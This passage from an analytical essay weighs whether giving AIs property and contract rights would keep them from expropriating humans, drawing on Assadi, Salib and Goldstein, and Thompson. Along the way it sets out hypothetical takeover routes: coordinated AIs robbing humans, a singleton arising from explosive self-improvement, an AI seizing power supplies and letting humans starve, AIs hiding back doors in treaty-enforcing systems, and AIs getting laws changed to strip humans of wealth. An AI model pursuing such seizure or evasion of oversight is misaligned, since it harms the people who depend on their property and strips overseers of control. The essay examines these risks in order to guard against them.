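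Assadi also argues from history that conquerors seldom take everything. The British left some Indian royal houses with their lands until 1948, and neither the Mongols nor the conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they conquered. Tasmania is the clearest case he knows of in which conquerors gained by taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its people lost most of their technology. British settlers found no authorities they could negotiate with, killed many of the inhabitants in a short war, and sent the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He concludes that the danger is greatest when a very advanced society suddenly meets a much weaker one. If AIs instead joined the human economy gradually, each new kind would enter a system that already protected human owners.

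His account of the Cherokee is less reassuring. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as Jefferson wanted. Andrew Jackson's government took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi calls this a mistake that hurt the United States, because other Native American nations then had less reason to trust American offers, and the wars with them got worse. But white landowners don't seem to have concluded that the government would take their farms next. They could see that it was robbing a group they didn't belong to. Grace's dividing line would work the same way, and in this case the victims had been trading with their neighbours for generations.

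Partial expropriation could also be fatal, even though an Indian prince could lose a tenth of his land and remain a prince. Someone might have $500,000, just enough to live on forever with a return of 10 per cent a year and the cost of necessities rising by 6 per cent a year. If the AIs took a tenth of it, the money would run out after roughly 60 years.

### Better coordination, or a single AI

AIs that coordinated perfectly wouldn't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, so they could rob humans without starting a wider panic. Assadi doubts that they would coordinate this well. Even fully rational parties fail to agree when they can't reveal their strength without giving away an advantage, or when they can't commit to keeping a promise. Reading each other's code might not help much, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Two AIs could jointly build a third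 to enforce their treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

AIs that coordinate imperfectly might still be able to take human property if humans were far worse at coordinating. People coordinate better than animals do, and they take animals' land without worrying about precedent. Assadi borrows Grace's reply that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, and that people don't hire them mainly because nobody can explain the offer to them. Humans can understand an offer, and Assadi adds that Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may not understand its corporate structure.

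Filan raises the harder case of pigs, which in some sense understand that they don't want to die. If fear of becoming the next victim restrained the powerful, people who expected to share the world with more powerful AIs would already have stopped eating pigs, and mostly they haven't. Assadi answers that animals don't respect any such rule themselves, and that most people have never thought about how AIs will judge them. Both points are true, but people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about it, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat.

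An AI stronger than all the others combined would have nobody to fear. Assadi thinks such an AI could emerge if AIs improved their own software explosively. Whether they could do so depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up without limit if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. He thinks the past value for AI is about as likely to be above 1 as below. But past progress also relied on more chips and data, which would be scarce in a sudden explosion, so he puts the chance of an explosion at only 5 to 10 per cent. A few dominant AIs might be nearly as dangerous as one. Grace notes that three agents who together are as strong as everyone else would find it much easier to organise a takeover than millions would.

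### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to have rights to make contracts, own property and sue, but for a different reason. They compare humans and AIs to players in a game with these payoffs:

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for humans, 0 for AIs |
| Humans leave AIs alone | 0 for humans, 5,000 for AIs | 3,000 each |

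Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would have had if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had won. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an AI's promise to design a vaccine in return for computing power. Suppose each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack, so both prefer to go on trading.

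The result is sensitive to discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave it out and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But steady discounting limits the total value of all future trades. If each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than attacking is worth.

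They acknowledge a bigger limitation, which is that AI rights give humans no safety once humans have nothing to sell. Like Noah Smith, they think a shortage of chips could keep human work worth buying for a long time. But an AI that is short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Trade in land or minerals also keeps the peace only until the AIs have bought what they want, and the valley's 250 sellers have already sold theirs.

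Assadi designed his argument to work without human labour, since he assumes that humans may live entirely on investments. That makes it far more relevant to the valley, although it depends on AIs fearing a precedent, which they may not.

### Thompson's rational autocrat

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson considers a superintelligence that doesn't care about humans and wants their zinc. If governments can punish theft severely enough, and the punishment costs them less than the theft does, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then removes one protection at a time.

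If humans can't punish the AI but can move their production to a rival AI, it takes only a little, so as not to drive them away. If they can't leave, it may still prefer to tax them. Suppose it gets *S* in the year when it steals everything and *s* in each later year, because people who have lost everything produce less. Taxing them gives it *T* every year. It values next year's income at a fraction *δ* of this year's. It prefers taxation if

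*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 100, *s* is 5 and *T* is 30, this holds when *δ* is at least 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, so he thinks it would rule as a "rational autocrat". In his last case, the AI has only one chance to steal, and people produce just enough for themselves until it pays them in advance to produce more. He concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can neither punish the AI nor escape from it, and the AI is also short-sighted.

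All these protections except punishment assume that humans go on making something the AI wants. But an AI doesn't need a holdout's work to profit from her field. If it takes the field and covers it with solar panels, it earns $50,000 this year and every year after that. *S* and *s* are then equal, so the left side of the formula is zero, and the AI takes the field however patient it is. Her refusal to grow wheat wouldn't deter it. Thompson suggests that humans might pay an AI to stop harming them even if it had no use for their output, but the non-owners have no money.

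Even when the model works, it doesn't describe respect for property. Thompson says the taxation in his model is a kind of theft, because humans get nothing in return.

### Changing the law without breaking it

AIs could also take human property legally, by getting the law changed. Grace's account partly covers this. She counts a law that let people rob one nationality as a breach of the underlying promise, even if a parliament passed it. But a tax that applied equally to humans and AIs would be harder to recognise as robbery.

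If a government taxed everyone's investment income at 20 per cent, a person who earned a 10 per cent return would keep 8 per cent. If the cost of her necessities rose by 6 per cent a year, she would need $1 million to live on forever instead of $500,000. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, she would keep only 6 per cent, and no amount would be enough. If the government spent the money on power lines and chip research, AI owners would get much of it back, so they would have little reason to see the tax as a threat to property. Assadi himself notes that property law has varied widely between societies that all protected property.

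Salib and Goldstein consider the reverse worry, that humans might tax AIs into poverty if AIs couldn't vote. They reply that foreign companies can't vote either, and that governments rarely tax them so heavily because everyone would then lose the benefits of trading with them. That incentive wouldn't protect humans who had lost their political power and had nothing to trade. Kulveit expects humans to lose that power. In Zvi's summary of his account, humans' share of capital and their capacity for violence both fall to zero, and then they lose control of the state.

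AIs with strict side-constraints might refuse to collect such a tax. But if they followed Nozick, they would also refuse to collect the taxes that paid for Moravec's pension.

### What it costs to give AIs a stake

If Assadi's plan works perfectly, AIs earn wages, buy shares and land, and never steal, because they have so much to lose. But they can also lawfully acquire most of the world's capital, and the human share of wealth falls as AIs save more than humans do. Zvi makes this point against Assadi. In Korinek's model, AIs having no property rights was one of the conditions that could save humans. Assadi would give up that protection to make theft less likely.

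Assadi argues that companies would build AIs only if they expected to recover the cost, so they would have a strong incentive to train AIs to want to hand over part of their wages. He would also consider letting a company keep a stake of less than 100 per cent in its AI's earnings. Filan replies that a company that can make an AI want to hand over its wages can presumably make it want other things too, such as not hurting people, and then property rights would add little. Assadi agrees that property rights would add little if such training worked forever, but he wants a second protection in case the values of later AIs drift.

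Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to report what they use their computing power for, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. These duties would not stop an AI from buying farmland. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI become ungovernable, even if it had done no harm yet.

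The valley's holdouts and sellers gain something from the bargain because they have property that the AIs might otherwise take. The 700 non-owners own nothing the AIs could take, and they still have to bid against the AIs for food.
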